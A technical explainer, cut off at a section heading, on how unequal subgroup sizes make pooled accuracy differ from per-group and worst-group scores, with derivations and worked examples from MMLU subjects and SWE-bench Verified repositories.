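# How unequal subgroup sizes distort pooled performance scores

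## What a pooled score averages over

Developers test an AI system by running it on a test set, a collection of cases whose right answers they know. They mark each output and report the average mark over the whole test set, which is called a pooled score. If each output is either right or wrong, the pooled score is the system's accuracy, the fraction of cases it got right.

Most test sets mix different kinds of cases. A set of medical images comes from patients of different ages and ethnicities, and an exam for language models covers many school subjects. A subgroup (or simply group) is a part of the test set whose cases share a property such as an ethnicity, a language, a school subject or a code repository. Groups usually differ in size, and systems usually do better on some than on others. The pooled score counts every case once, so a group with sixteen times as many cases as another has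 sixteen times the influence on the result. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, describe accuracy over a full sample as a weighted average in which the largest groups dominate. They study survey respondents simulated by language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any system.

### Definitions and formulas

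Suppose a test set has $N$ cases and each case $i$ receives a mark $m_i$, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each case belongs to exactly one of $G$ groups. Group $g$ has $n_g$ cases, and its score $s_g$ is the average mark of those cases:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} m_i$$

A group share is a group's fraction of the test set, $w_g = n_g / N$. The mix is the full set of group shares, which add up to one.

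*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines disaggregated evaluation as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes the standard approach, in which evaluators split the test data by group and compute the score, and usually a confidence interval, for each group.

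The pooled score, which many papers call the micro-average, is

$$\text{pooled score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i = \sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g\, s_g$$

Both expressions give the same number, because a group's average multiplied by its number of cases is the sum of its marks. Anyone can therefore calculate the pooled score from just the group scores and each group's share of the cases. This holds for any metric that is a plain average over cases. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) call such metrics decomposable in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. F1, a common score for classifiers, is not decomposable.

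The unweighted group average, or macro-average, counts each group once whatever its size:

$$\text{unweighted group average} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} s_g$$

The worst-group score is the score of the group on which the system does worst, and the gap is the distance from there to the best group:

$$\text{worst-group score} = \min_g s_g \qquad\qquad \text{gap} = \max_g s_g - \min_g s_g$$

These formulas assume that a higher score is better. With an error rate, the worst group has the highest value. Names vary a little between papers. For example, *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) calls the lowest accuracy on any group "worst-case group accuracy" and reports it alongside accuracy on the whole dataset.

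The pooled score is the chance that the system gets a case right when the case is picked at random from the whole test set. The unweighted average is the chance of a right answer when a group is picked first, with every group equally likely, and a case is then picked at random from that group. The worst-group score is the chance of a right answer for a case picked at random from the group that the system serves worst. The gap measures how much the chance of a right answer depends on which group a case comes from, so it can be zero for a system that is equally bad for everyone.

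A group can be as small as one person. *StreamProfileBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models infer a user's profile from a stream of data, has far longer records for some users than for others. Its appendix proves that the micro-average weights each user by the length of their record, so the most active users affect the score most. The macro-average takes the mean within each user and then the mean across users, which gives every user equal weight regardless of record length. The micro-average is the right score for estimating how well a model does on a random entry from the pooled records, and the macro-average is right for estimating how well it does on a random user.

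### A worked example

Take a test set of 1,000 cases in three groups. Group A has 800 cases, and the system is right on 95% of them. Group B has 150 cases and an accuracy of 85%, and group C has 50 cases and an accuracy of 60%. The pooled score is

$$0.80 \times 95 + 0.15 \times 85 + 0.05 \times 60 = 76 + 12.75 + 3 = 91.75\%$$

Suppose a system scores 95% on group A, 85% on group B and 60% on group C, and these groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the test cases. The pooled score is 91.75%, while the unweighted average of the three group scores is $(95 + 85 + 60)/3 = 80\%$. Group C contributes only 3 points to the pooled score, so if the system got every case in group C wrong, the pooled score would still be 88.75%.

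Now reverse the sizes, so that group A has 50 cases and group C has 800:

$$0.05 \times 95 + 0.15 \times 85 + 0.80 \times 60 = 4.75 + 12.75 + 48 = 65.5\%$$

The pooled score has dropped by more than 26 points, though the system is the same and no group's score has changed.

| Measure | Sizes 800, 150, 50 | Sizes 50, 150, 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled score | 91.75% | 65.5% |
| Unweighted group average | 80% | 80% |
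| Score of the median group | 85% | 85% |
| Worst-group score | 60% | 60% |
| Gap, best group to worst group | 35 points | 35 points |
| Largest distance of any group from the pooled score | 31.75 points | 29.5 points |

The last row is included because "gap" can be defined in another way. By default, Fairlearn, a Python package for fairness assessment, computes the difference between the highest and lowest group scores, but it can also compute the largest distance between any group's score and the overall score. That second measure depends on the subgroup mix because the overall score does. In the original test set, group C lies farthest from the pooled score. After the reversal, group A, the best group, lies farthest, and the measure changes even though the group scores stay the same. The difference between the best and worst groups doesn't depend on the mix, and "gap" on its own refers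 to that difference here.

A gap can also be measured as a ratio. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system with a false negative rate (the fraction of positive cases it misses) of 0.01 for women and 0.1 for non-binary people. The difference is 0.09, but the system misses positive cases ten times as often for non-binary people. In the three-group example, the 35-point gap in accuracy corresponds to error rates of 5% and 40%, so the higher rate is eight times the lower.

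Which of these numbers to put first depends on what the system is for. Fairlearn's user guide page *Performing a Fairness Assessment* suggests summarizing disparity as the difference or ratio between the best and worst groups. It suggests also reporting the worst group's performance when the goal is to guarantee everyone a minimum quality of service, as in speech recognition.

"Typical subgroup" here means the unweighted group average, which is 80% in the example. The score of the median group, the middle one when groups are ranked by score, is a reasonable alternative. It is less sensitive to a single extreme group, which is not always an advantage. If group C's accuracy fell from 60% to 10%, the unweighted average would fall to about 63%, but the median would stay at 85%.

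The unweighted average has its own weakness, because it depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. Splitting group A into two groups of 400, each with 95% accuracy, raises the unweighted average from 80% to 83.75%. Merging groups B and C instead creates a group with 78.75% accuracy, which raises the unweighted average to about 86.9% and the worst-group score from 60% to 78.75%. The pooled score stays at 91.75% either way, because it depends on which cases are in the test set and not on how they are grouped. Kutzner and colleagues advise researchers to define their groups before validation, based on the decision at hand rather than the data. Following this advice prevents evaluators from changing the groups later to get a better score.

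### Three mixes

An average over groups always uses some mix, and it is easy to confuse three of them.

- The test set's mix is the set of shares that the collected cases happen to have. The pooled score uses it.
- The target population's mix is the set of shares among the people or cases on which the system will be used.
- Equal shares, $1/G$ for each group, are the mix behind the unweighted average. Few real populations look like this.

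Suppose a hospital plans to use the system from the example, and 60% of its patients belong to group A, 25% to group B and 15% to group C. The expected accuracy there is $0.60 \times 95 + 0.25 \times 85 + 0.15 \times 60 = 87.25\%$. The same group scores therefore give an accuracy of 91.75% on the test set, 87.25% in the hospital and 80% under equal shares. Each figure is correct for its own mix of groups, but mistaking one for another gives an error of at least 4.5 percentage points.

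Survey researchers routinely weight respondents so that people from under-sampled parts of the population count for more. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses these weights to evaluate a predictive model. The metric is coverage, the fraction of respondents whose true answer falls inside the set of answers that the model predicts. Overall coverage and each group's coverage are weighted averages, and the gap is the highest group coverage minus the lowest. Each group therefore counts toward overall coverage according to its share of the total weight, not its share of respondents.

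The hospital calculation assumes that group C's cases in the test set resemble group C's patients in the hospital. If the test set contains only the younger members of group C, correcting the group's share will not correct its score. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish the source population, from which the data come, from the target population. They show more generally that when selection into the data is biased, results by group may also be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

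*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is an AI model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy have wider confidence intervals because they allow for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. The wider intervals do not correct for a mix of subjects that differs from what users ask about. If a benchmark has few questions on a subject that users ask about all the time, the wider population of similar questions is assumed to have few as well.

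An evaluator who builds a new test set can choose its mix of groups. Barocas and colleagues discuss two conflicting designs. A test set that mirrors the population of interest shows what that population will experience, barring spurious correlations, but it may contain very few cases from small groups. They say conclusive evidence about differences between groups in general requires a roughly balanced dataset with sufficient data on each group. In a perfectly balanced test set, the pooled score equals the unweighted average of the group scores, and neither estimates accuracy in a population whose groups differ in size.

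### Subgroups are not classes

The terms "micro" and "macro" can be confusing because most machine learning software uses them for averages over classes, not subgroups. Classes are the answers a classifier chooses between, such as "malignant" or "benign". Subgroups are kinds of case, such as older patients, patients with darker skin, or images from one particular hospital.

*Metrics and scoring*, part of the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, gives the usual definitions of three averages. The macro average is the plain mean of the scores for each class. The weighted average weights each class's score by the number of cases that belong to it. The micro average is the score computed from the underlying counts, added up over all classes. When every case has exactly one label and the calculation includes all labels, micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy. Balanced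 accuracy is the macro average of recall, the fraction of a class's cases that the classifier labels correctly.

The same arithmetic applies to classes of unequal size. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which a classifier gets 80 of 100 cases right across three classes. Micro recall is 80.0%, but macro recall is 74.4% because one class has a recall of only 50%. The macro score can also be higher than the micro score. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.84 against a micro F1 of 0.89 on Covertype, a dataset of forest cover types, but a macro F1 slightly above the micro F1 on a dataset of dry beans, where the classifier performed well on the smaller classes.

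A good macro-average over classes is no evidence that a system works for every subgroup. Barocas and colleagues describe a test set with 90 cases from group A, all of which the system gets right, and 10 from group B, all of which it gets wrong. The pooled accuracy is 90%. Suppose also that half the cases in each group are malignant and half benign. Each class then has 45 cases from group A and 5 from group B, so recall is 90% for both. Balanced accuracy is therefore also 90%, and comparing it with ordinary accuracy would not reveal the failure on group B. The unweighted average accuracy over groups is 50%, and the worst-group accuracy is zero.

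Some researchers combine the two divisions. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) defines each group by both an attribute value and a class, so a binary attribute and a binary label make four groups. It reports the equal-weight mean of the four accuracies and the lowest of them. If a model fails only on the positive cases of one minority, its worst-group score will therefore be low.

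Other papers apply "micro" and "macro" directly to groups of test cases, as this report does. *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping* (2026), on robot hands that must avoid touching a forbidden part of an object, sorts 2,793 test cases into 27 combinations of object category and forbidden part. Its micro scores largely reflect a single category, so its main results are macro scores. In *GENEB* (2026), by contrast, which tests 40 genome models on 100 tasks, averaging over 13 task categories instead of over all 100 tasks left the models' ranking almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.988).

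Accuracy labeled "unweighted" can still be the pooled score. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) defines unweighted accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the number of samples, which is the pooled score. It describes weighted accuracy as the average of the class accuracies, weighted by the number of samples in each class. This is also the pooled score, by the identity that links the two expressions for it above.

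## How group sizes push the pooled score up or down

In the three-group example, the pooled score was 11.75 points above the unweighted group average, and reversing the group sizes put it 14.5 points below. A short formula gives this difference for any test set. The difference depends on how much the groups vary in size and score, and on whether larger groups tend to score higher.

### The covariance identity

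Let $\bar n = N/G$ be the mean group size and $\bar s$ the unweighted group average. The covariance of size and score measures whether larger groups tend to score higher. To compute it, take each group's distance from the mean size, multiply it by the group's distance from the mean score, and average these products over the groups:

$$\operatorname{cov}(n, s) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} (n_g - \bar n)(s_g - \bar s)$$

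Multiplying out the brackets leaves the average of $n_g s_g$ minus the product of the two means:

$$\operatorname{cov}(n, s) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} n_g s_g - \bar n\,\bar s$$

By the formula for the pooled score, the products $n_g s_g$ add up to $N$ times the pooled score. Dividing by $G$ turns this into $\bar n$ times the pooled score, so the covariance equals $\bar n \times (\text{pooled score} - \bar s)$. Dividing by $\bar n$ gives the identity:

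$$\text{pooled score} - \bar s = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(n, s)}{\bar n}$$

In the three-group example, the mean size is 333.3 and the mean score is 80%.

| Group | Size minus mean size | Score minus mean score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (800 cases, 95%) | 466.7 | 15 | 7,000 |
| B (150 cases, 85%) | −183.3 | 5 | −916.7 |
| C (50 cases, 60%) | −283.3 | −20 | 5,666.7 |

The products add up to 11,750. Dividing by the number of groups, three, gives a covariance of 3,916.7, and dividing that by the mean group size gives 11.75 points.

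Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the same relation for surveys, replacing group size with an indicator of whether each person ended up in the sample. Meng stresses that the relation is exact and needs no mathematical or probabilistic assumptions, because one side is a rearrangement of the other. It therefore holds for any number of groups, provided the metric is a plain average over cases.

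Economists use a version with shares instead of sizes:

$$\text{pooled score} - \bar s = \sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(w_g - \frac{1}{G}\right)(s_g - \bar s)$$

Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, build on this formula, which Olley and Pakes introduced in 1996. It expresses an industry's productivity as the plain mean over its firms plus a term that is positive when more productive firms have larger market shares. Melitz and Polanec call that term a covariance but point out that a covariance would normally also be divided by the number of firms, $G$. The shares already include that division, so anyone who applies a standard covariance function to shares has to multiply the result by $G$.

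The share version also shows how much each group contributes to the difference. In the example, group A adds 7 points because it is large and scores well. Group C adds 5.67 points, almost half of the 11.75-point difference, because it is small and has the lowest score. Group B subtracts 0.92 points because it is small but scores above average.

A rise in the covariance term is a real gain in an industry, because it means that production has shifted towards more productive firms, but the same rise in a test set may only mean that the developers collected more easy cases.

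### Correlation, variation in size and variation in score

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Writing $r$ for the correlation between size and score, $\sigma_n$ for the standard deviation of the sizes and $\sigma_s$ for that of the scores, the identity becomes

$$\text{pooled score} - \bar s = r \times \frac{\sigma_n}{\bar n} \times \sigma_s$$

The middle factor is the coefficient of variation of the sizes, which is zero when all groups are equally large. The example has a correlation of 0.800, a coefficient of variation of 0.998 and a standard deviation of 14.72 points, and their product is 11.75 points. Both standard deviations must be calculated with $G$ as the divisor. Using $G-1$, as the usual sample formula does, would give a product of 17.6 points here. Meng credits this form to Senn, who used it in 2007 to compare a weighted average of study results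 with their plain mean.

When a system tends to score higher on larger groups, its pooled score is higher than its score on a typical group. This is common when developers draw training and test data from the same source, since a group with little training data will often also have few test cases.

When group size and score are negatively correlated, the largest groups score worst, and the pooled score understates how well the system works for a typical group. Suppose most customers of a transcription service speak the one language it handles badly, and the rest are spread over twenty languages it handles well. The pooled score will be low, although the service works well in almost every language. It is still the right estimate for a randomly chosen customer. The pooled score can also overstate performance for the worst group, because an average is never lower than its lowest component. In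 the reversed example, the pooled score is 5.5 points above group C's score.

When group size and group score have zero correlation, the pooled score equals the unweighted average of the group scores, no matter how unequal the group sizes are. With 400, 160 and 340 cases in groups A, B and C, the pooled score is exactly 80%, and the gap between the highest and lowest group scores is still 35 points.

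Agreement between the pooled score and the unweighted average is no evidence that a system treats groups alike. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested WRU, software that guesses people's race or ethnicity from their names, on North Carolina voters who had reported their own. The sample had 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters. Using only surnames, WRU was right for 95.7% of the White voters, 79.2% of the Hispanic voters, 61.5% of the Asian voters and 16.7% of the Black voters, a gap of 79 points between the highest and lowest. The pooled score is still close to the unweighted average, at 63.5% and 63.3%, because the correlation between group size and accuracy is only 0.03 and the coefficient of variation of the group sizes is only 0.19. The two averages also nearly agree in *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), whose groups are almost equal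 in size, although one coding model resolves 59.4% of 192 bug fixes and 48.3% of 189 feature requests.

Medical statisticians meet the same problem in trials that assign whole clusters of people, such as clinics or schools, to a treatment. They call cluster size informative when outcomes or treatment effects depend on it. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) explains that, for a difference in means, the average over participants and the average over clusters differ only if the treatment effect depends on cluster size. *Who's Winning?* (2026) adds that more variation in cluster size, which corresponds to the coefficient of variation in the identity, can widen this difference. *Saturation in G* (2026) suggests that the average over clusters may suit trials whose outcome measures how clusters behave.

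The same reasoning applies to an upgrade from one model to another on a fixed test set. Replacing each group's score with its gain gives

$$\text{pooled gain} - \text{average group gain} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(n, \text{gain})}{\bar n}$$

If the new model is 3 points better in every group, the pooled score and the unweighted average of the group scores both rise by 3 points, even if scores correlate strongly with group size. The pooled gain is larger than the typical group's gain only if the larger groups gained more.

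### How little a small group moves the score

Suppose a group has share $p$ and its score is $d$ points below the score $R$ on all other cases. Then

$$\text{pooled score} = (1-p)R + p(R-d) = R - p\,d$$

The group lowers the pooled score by only $p \times d$. For example, a group with a 2% share and a 40-point deficit lowers it by 0.8 points. On a test set of 1,000 cases with a pooled accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the pooled score, which measures how much the score varies by chance between samples, is about 0.95 points. The 0.8-point drop is smaller than that, so a reader who sees only the pooled score could not distinguish it from chance variation.

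The deficit in this formula is the gap between the group's score and the score on the other cases. If the gap is measured from the pooled score instead, it is multiplied by $1-p$, because the group's own poor results lower the pooled score. This shrinks the gap only slightly for a small group but halves it for a group that makes up half the test set.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audits models that forecast the course of Alzheimer's disease and give a range of likely values for each patient. Overall coverage, the fraction of ranges that contain the true value, always met its target, but a standard method fell short for the highest-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. In one audit, ranges with a 90% target covered only 83% of the true values for patients with a high score on a dementia rating scale. If such patients made up a tenth of the data,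 overall coverage would still reach 90% with 90.8% coverage for everyone else.

### The lowest score compatible with a pooled score

A pooled accuracy $P$ and a group's share $p$ are enough to work out how bad the group's accuracy could be. The worst case is that the system gets everything outside the group right, so that all the errors fall inside it. Errors make up $1-P$ of all cases, which is $(1-P)/p$ of the group's cases. The group's accuracy is therefore at least

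$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-P}{p}\right)$$

If pooled accuracy is 95% and a group makes up 5% of the cases, the system could be wrong on every case in the group and right on every other case. More generally, a system can get every case in a group wrong whenever the group's share of the cases is no larger than the pooled error rate.

| Group share | Lowest group accuracy if pooled accuracy is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 99% |
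|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

These figures are lower limits, and real groups usually do better. Group B in the three-group example has a 15% share and an accuracy of 85%, though the formula allows an accuracy as low as 45%. But if a developer publishes only a pooled accuracy of 95%, readers can't rule out the figures in the middle column.

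The bound also limits how large a group can be when its score and the overall score are known. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that infer gender from photographs of faces. They formed groups by combining demographic attributes with conditions such as lighting and image quality, and left out groups with too few images for a stable estimate. One classifier had an overall accuracy of 92.34% but only 65.91% on the worst remaining group. That group could make up at most $7.66/34.09$, or 22.5%, of the images, even if the classifier made no mistakes on the others. A larger group with that score would have pulled the overall accuracy below 92.34%.

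Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, apply this worst-case reasoning to estimate a model's highest average loss over all subgroups that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, without listing the subgroups in advance. The evaluator chooses which attributes may define a subgroup, such as age and race. The result is the average expected loss over the worst-served fraction $\alpha$. If a subgroup may be any set of cases, even one picked because the answers were wrong, the highest error rate is the bound above, $(1-P)/\alpha$, up to a maximum of one. Allowing only subgroups defined by age and race will usually give a lower figure, because people of the same age and race rarely all get wrong answers.

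Li and colleagues also suggest setting the highest acceptable loss and finding the smallest subgroup share for which the model is guaranteed to stay within it. With a pooled error rate of 5% and a limit of 20%, the bound guarantees acceptable results only for groups with a share of at least 25%. For a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, they instead choose $\alpha$, the minimum subgroup share, from the data. To protect patients aged 50 or older of every race, they set it to 5%, the share of the smallest such group.

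A limit on average change also allows large changes in small groups. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that modify their own prompts, tools and code. One of its safeguards accepts a modification only if the average absolute change in performance on previously successful tasks is at most $\delta$. Performance on a subgroup with a share $w$ of those tasks can still change by up to $\delta/w$. If $\delta$ is 2 points and the subgroup has a 4% share, its performance could fall by 50 points. For a subgroup with a share below 2%, the limit allows a drop of any size.

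A stricter safeguard limits the average change over the most affected fraction $\alpha$ of tasks, which protects every subgroup that makes up at least that fraction. Cai and colleagues find that, in the worst case, this requires about $1/\alpha$ times as many test tasks for the same precision, or 20 times as many for groups of 5%.

They also use a covariance argument to limit how far any subgroup can fall behind the average gain. If the gain has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all tasks, then every subgroup with a share of at least $w$ has an average gain of at least

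$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-w}{w}}$$

Suppose a modification raises scores by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. A subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the tasks can average up to 3 standard deviations below the overall mean, so it could lose as much as 27 points. All subgroups of that size or larger are guaranteed to improve only if the standard deviation is below 1 point. Reporting how much gains vary from task to task therefore lets readers work out how much a subgroup could have lost, even when nobody has labeled the groups.

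### A group's share of the errors

If group $g$ has share $w_g$ and error rate $e_g$, and the pooled error rate is $E$, then

$$\text{group's share of all errors} = \frac{w_g\, e_g}{E}$$

In the three-group example, group C has 5% of the cases and a 40% error rate, and the pooled error rate is 8.25%. Group C therefore accounts for $0.05 \times 40 / 8.25$, or 24%, of the errors. In Pipal and colleagues' sample of voters, Black voters are 28% of the people and account for 63% of WRU's errors.

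A small group can account for most of the errors when errors are rare elsewhere. If a group makes up 5% of the pool and its error rate stays at 40%, its share of all errors grows as developers improve the system on everything else.

| Error rate on other cases | Pooled accuracy | Group's share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.5% | 17% |
| 5% | 93.25% | 30% |
| 2% | 96.1% | 51% |
| 1% | 97.05% | 68% |
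| 0.5% | 97.5% | 81% |

The group's results are the same in every row. Its errors always amount to 2% of all cases, so they make up a larger share of the errors as the total number of errors falls. For the group to cause more than half of the errors, its error rate must be more than $(1-p)/p$ times that of the other cases, which is 19 times for a group of 5%. This is impossible when the system gets 10% of the other cases wrong, because the group's error rate would have to be above 100%. When the system gets only 1% of them wrong, the group's error rate has to be just above 19%.

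The pooled accuracy in this example cannot exceed 98% unless the group's results improve. Developers can raise it by more than nine points before they have to work on the group to raise it further.

### The effective number of groups

A test set may cover many groups and still get nearly all its cases from a few. The effective number of groups measures this:

$$G_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g^2}$$

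The sum of squared shares is the chance that two cases, each drawn at random from the whole test set, belong to the same group. The effective number of groups is the reciprocal of that sum. With $G$ equal groups, the sum is $1/G$ and the effective number is $G$. If one group has almost all the cases, the effective number is close to one. For shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, the sum is 0.665 and the effective number is 1.50. The sample of voters has four groups and an effective number of 3.86. Economists use the same sum to measure market concentration.

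The effective number is tied to the coefficient of variation in the identity. Since $\sum w_g^2 = (1 + (\sigma_n/\bar n)^2)/G$, the coefficient of variation equals $\sqrt{G/G_{\text{eff}} - 1}$. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so

$$|\text{pooled score} - \bar s| \;\le\; \sigma_s\sqrt{\frac{G}{G_{\text{eff}}} - 1}$$

The square root depends only on the group sizes, so an evaluator can compute it before testing any system. In the three-group example, the square root is almost exactly 1, so the pooled score can differ from the unweighted average by at most about one standard deviation of the group scores.

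With many groups, the factor can be much larger. Suppose a test set has 100 groups, one of which contains half of the cases while the other 99 split the rest equally. The effective number of groups is 3.96 and the factor is 4.9. If group scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of just 0.1 between size and score puts the pooled score 4.9 points above the unweighted average. In this example, that small correlation means that the large group scores about a standard deviation above the average group. Meng gives a more extreme example from election polling, where a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a survey and supporting Donald Trump made about 2.3 million responses roughly as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

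Like the unweighted average, the effective number depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. Splitting group A in half raises it from 1.50 to 2.90 without changing any cases. It also doesn't depend on the groups' scores, so the original and reversed versions of the three-group test set both have an effective number of 1.50, although their pooled scores are far apart.

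## Test sets for language models and coding agents

Tests of language models usually combine questions from many subjects, and tests of coding agents combine tasks from many software projects. The number of questions or tasks in each group often depends on how much material the test's developers could collect, which may have little to do with how often users need each subject or project.

### Law and moral scenarios in MMLU

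MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam for language models with 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. It is so easy for today's best models that it can't separate them. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang ran 25 older models on it and already cited a score of 90.04% for Google's Gemini Ultra. MMLU still illustrates weighting well because many developers have reported scores on it and its group sizes are public.

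EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for an evaluation tool, lists 14,042 questions. Professional law (1,534 questions) and moral scenarios (895) together account for 17.3% of the weight in the pooled score but only 3.5% in the unweighted average of subject scores. The ten smallest subjects, with 100 questions each, account for 7.1% of the weight in the pooled score and 17.5% in the unweighted average. The effective number of subjects is 29.9, so the pooled score can differ from the unweighted average by at most 0.95 standard deviations of the subject scores.

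Whether the pooled score is higher or lower depends on which subjects a model finds hard. By the covariance identity in its share version, professional law contributes

$$\left(\frac{1534}{14042}-\frac{1}{57}\right)(s_{\text{law}}-\bar s) = 0.092\,(s_{\text{law}}-\bar s)$$

to the difference between the two averages. A model that scores 20 points below its own average on law therefore loses 1.8 points in the pooled score relative to the unweighted one. A hard subject with 100 questions has the opposite effect, but each point below average adds only 0.010 points. It would take about nine such subjects, all as far below average as law, to cancel law's effect.

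Some small subjects in MMLU have been hard for language models. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions. On most questions in abstract algebra and high school mathematics, fewer than half of the models were right, whereas on every marketing question more than half were right.

Newer models have a different accuracy profile across subjects. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports accuracy by subject for two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The table below shows ten subjects from one of its test settings. The last column uses the identity to calculate how much each subject contributes to the difference between the larger model's pooled score and its unweighted average over these ten subjects.

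| Subject | Questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Contribution, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 44.5% | 64.7% | −3.67 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 61.2% | 73.0% | −0.69 |
| Professional psychology | 612 | 75.3% | 87.1% | +0.26 |
| Moral disputes | 346 | 69.7% | 80.9% | −0.02 |
| Prehistory | 324 | 75.6% | 92.0% | −0.34 |
| Philosophy | 311 | 67.8% | 79.7% | +0.01 |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 84.0% | 87.7% | −0.50 |
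| Jurisprudence | 108 | 79.6% | 86.1% | −0.47 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 72.0% | 90.0% | −0.78 |
| Global facts | 100 | 47.0% | 58.0% | +1.70 |
| **Pooled score** | 4,493 | 60.8% | 75.4% | |
| **Unweighted average** | | 67.7% | 79.9% | |

For Qwen3-32B, the pooled score is 4.5 points below the unweighted average, but the difference shrinks to 0.6 points when professional law is excluded. The model scores even lower on global facts than on law, but global facts has few questions, so its low weight raises the pooled score relative to the unweighted average. Abstract algebra also has few questions, but Qwen3-32B scores high on it, so its low weight lowers the pooled score. For the older models, it had the opposite effect.

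The choice of average also affects how much better the larger model looks. Its pooled score is 14.7 points higher than the smaller model's, while its unweighted average is about 12 points higher. The pooled difference is larger because the larger model scores 20 points higher in law, the subject with the most questions.

These ten subjects include the two largest and lean towards the humanities, so the difference over all 57 subjects is probably smaller. As a rough guide, if a model had an unweighted average of 85% over all 57 subjects and Qwen3-32B's scores on law and moral scenarios, those two subjects alone would put its pooled score 2.4 points below that average. The other 55 subjects could raise or lower the pooled score. For comparison, the largest discrepancy that Mai and Liang found between a developer's published MMLU score and their own was 5.0 points.

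Leaving out subjects changes the weights more drastically. HELM Lite, a leaderboard from the same research group, uses five MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. These contain 514 questions, 3.7% of the full exam, and omit the two largest subjects. Mai and Liang note that models' MMLU scores on HELM Lite often differ from their scores on all 57 subjects.

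### Django in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether coding agents can fix real problems in open-source Python software. An agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and it solves the task if its changes pass the project's tests. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 repositories, and 231 of them are from Django, a framework for building websites. The others are from SymPy (75), Sphinx (44), Matplotlib (34), scikit-learn (32), Astropy (22), xarray (22), pytest (19), Pylint (10), Requests (8), seaborn (2) and Flask (1).

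The effective number of repositories is 3.9. An agent that improves by 10 points on Django gains 4.6 points overall, while the same improvement on Requests adds less than 0.2 points. Small leads at the top of the leaderboard can therefore come from Django alone. In March 2026, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) listed the top agent at 78.8% and the next at 77.4%. That lead is seven tasks, equal to 3% of the number of Django tasks.

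A score of 78.8% on 500 tasks means 394 successes and 106 failures, but it doesn't show which repositories the failures came from. If all 106 were in Django, the agent solved 54% of the Django tasks and all the tasks from other repositories. If they were concentrated in the smallest repositories, the agent could have failed every task from seven of the 12, which have only 84 tasks in total. The unweighted average of the repositories' success rates could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 96%. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires success rates by repository.

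The unweighted average would be a poor replacement for the pooled score here. It gives each repository a twelfth of the weight, so the single Flask task would be worth 8.3 points and each Django task 0.04 points. An agent could gain more by solving the Flask task than by solving another 200 Django tasks. Combining the smallest repositories into one group would reduce this problem, but the result would then depend on how the evaluator combined them.

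Both averages also depend on whether the tests mark solutions correctly. Yu and colleagues wrote additional tests for 50.2% of the tasks and used them to recheck 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. In one Django task, for example, the code had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 solutions without the conversion passed.

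With the stronger tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The agents' scores fell by 14.56 points on average. A lower pooled score can also hide a worse result on a single repository. At 62.2%, the agent has 189 failures, and if they were all on Django tasks, its success rate there could be as low as 18%. If weak tests are more common in some repositories than in others, correcting them will also change the gaps between repositories' scores.

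### Changing the mix of questions

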